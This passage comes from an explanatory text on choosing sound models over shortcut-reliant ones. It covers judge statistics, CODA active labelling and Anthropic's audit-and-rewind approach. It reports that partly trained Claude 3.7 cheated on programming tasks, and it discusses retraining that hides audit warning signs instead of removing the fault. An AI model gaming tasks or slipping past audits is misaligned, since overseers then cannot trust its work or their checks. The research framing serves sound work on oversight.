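A long run of rejections may nevertheless show that the training method is bad. Suppose a method is equally likely to produce sound models 20% of the time or never. On average, 10% of models are then sound. If the judge is right 90% of the time, a model that passes at the first attempt has the usual 50% chance of being sound. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the method is probably the useless one, and the eleventh model has only about a 19% chance of being sound. This applies to retrained copies of a network, which may all have learned to rely on the grass. After several rejections, it makes more sense to change the data or the training method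 than to try another random seed.

When a judge rejects a model, asking another judge about it is worse than training a new model. Suppose a developer shows each candidate to up to five judges, each right 70% of the time, and accepts it as soon as one approves. The developer will then accept 83% of unsound candidates. An accepted candidate has about a 12% chance of being sound, hardly better than one picked at random.

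Developers also learn from each rejection and adjust the next attempt. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes developing advanced AI systems this way. The developer audits a model with several methods at various points in training. When an audit reveals a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary, changes it and tries again. For example, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and Anthropic partially corrected this by adjusting the training.

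In its essay, Anthropic acknowledges that each pass through the loop applies some selection pressure against the audits. A change that removes the warning sign may have removed the fault or only hidden it. Anthropic thinks it plausible that a developer with many excellent and varied audits could repeat the loop thousands of times without much damage, but with only two or three audits, a handful of repetitions could let a dangerous model through. These are judgements rather than measurements, and the severity also depends on how common misalignment is to begin with.

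A later experiment, Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, gives some reason for optimism. Claude repeatedly proposed training methods, tested them against benchmarks for ten known faults, such as deception, and found an improvement for all ten. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen during the search and in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the search had done more than exploit quirks of its own benchmarks. But the hidden tests measured faults that the researchers had already defined, so they provide little evidence about faults that none of the tests would detect.

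### Labels where the candidates disagree

If inputs from the new setting are available, a person can label some of them instead of inspecting the models. Inputs on which the candidates disagree are the most useful to label, because when two models disagree in a two-class task, exactly one of them is right.

Suppose the sound candidate is right on 90% of the photographs on which it and a shortcut model disagree. A single label then identifies the sound candidate 90% of the time, and a majority of five labels does so about 99% of the time, or about 98% if 5% of the labels are wrong. Reaching the same reliability with human verdicts that are 70% accurate would take more work. DivDis likewise needed very few labels to choose between its heads.

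The labelled photographs must come from a setting where the shortcut often fails. In the earlier example of 400 held-out photographs, the animal and background rules disagreed on 26. The background rule was right on 15 and the animal rule on 11, so labelling those 26 would have favoured the background shortcut.

Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, developed a method, CODA, that decides which inputs a person should label. It first combines the predictions of all candidates into provisional labels and uses these to estimate how often each candidate confuses one class with another. From the estimates it calculates $P_{\text{best}}$, the probability that each candidate is the most accurate. It then asks for the label that should reduce the uncertainty about the best model the most:

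$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(P_{\text{best}}) - \sum_c \hat{\pi}(c \mid x)\, H(P^c_{\text{best}})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\hat{\pi}(c \mid x)$ is the estimated probability that input $x$ belongs to class $c$. $P^c_{\text{best}}$ is what $P_{\text{best}}$ would become if $x$ turned out to belong to $c$. After each answer, CODA updates its estimates and chooses another input.

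Kay and colleagues tested it on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models. Fewer than 25 labels were enough to find a model within one percentage point of the best in over half of the tasks, and fewer than 100 were enough in over 80%. By comparison, the census study by Lage and colleagues used about 560 answers from people to examine 10 of the 500 trees. The two studies measured different things, but the gap gives an idea of how much more work it takes to ask people about models than about inputs.

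CODA is designed to find the model with the highest average accuracy, which is not always the one a user needs. In a toxic-comment detection task, the best model by this standard was 98% accurate on the larger class but only 54% on the smaller one. CODA was slow to find even this model, and did more than twice as badly as choosing examples to label at random. On the language task CoLA it did six times as badly, and after about 70 labels it chose a model that gave the same answer for every input. Kay and colleagues attribute both failures to unbalanced classes combined with biased models. A pool in which most models share a shortcut could cause similar trouble, since the provisional labels would also reflect the shortcut and put a model that doesn't rely on it at an initial disadvantage.

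People can also give wrong labels. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) studied this problem for computer programs, where several candidates can fit the same examples. In a study with 18 computer science students, some questions asked for the right output for a given input, and others offered a few options described in words. Choosing among options seemed to cause less confusion and fewer mistakes. A similar approach might work for models, such as asking a doctor which of two described patients is at greater risk.

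### When only inspection is available

Labels cannot replace inspection if nobody has inputs from the new setting, for example because a hospital has not yet bought its new scanner. Labels also don't help if every available input contains the shortcut, because the candidate models may then agree on all of them. Developers who suspect the shortcut can sometimes create the missing inputs by editing images, and inspecting the models can lead them to suspect it.

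In other cases the inputs exist but the correct labels do not. In the pneumonia project, for example, more data from the same hospitals would only have shown the same low risk for asthmatics. The researchers found the problem by reading what a model had learned.

Without such labels, nobody can check the verdicts against outcomes either, so $s$ and $a$ remain guesses. A developer can still estimate $a$ by mixing in some models with a planted shortcut and counting how many of them the judges accept. Anthropic suggests a similar exercise for its audits, in which researchers who know all the tests try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the audits need improving, but if they fail, that is only indirect evidence for the audits, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. Planted shortcuts likewise give only indirect evidence about how judges would handle shortcuts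 that nobody thought to plant.
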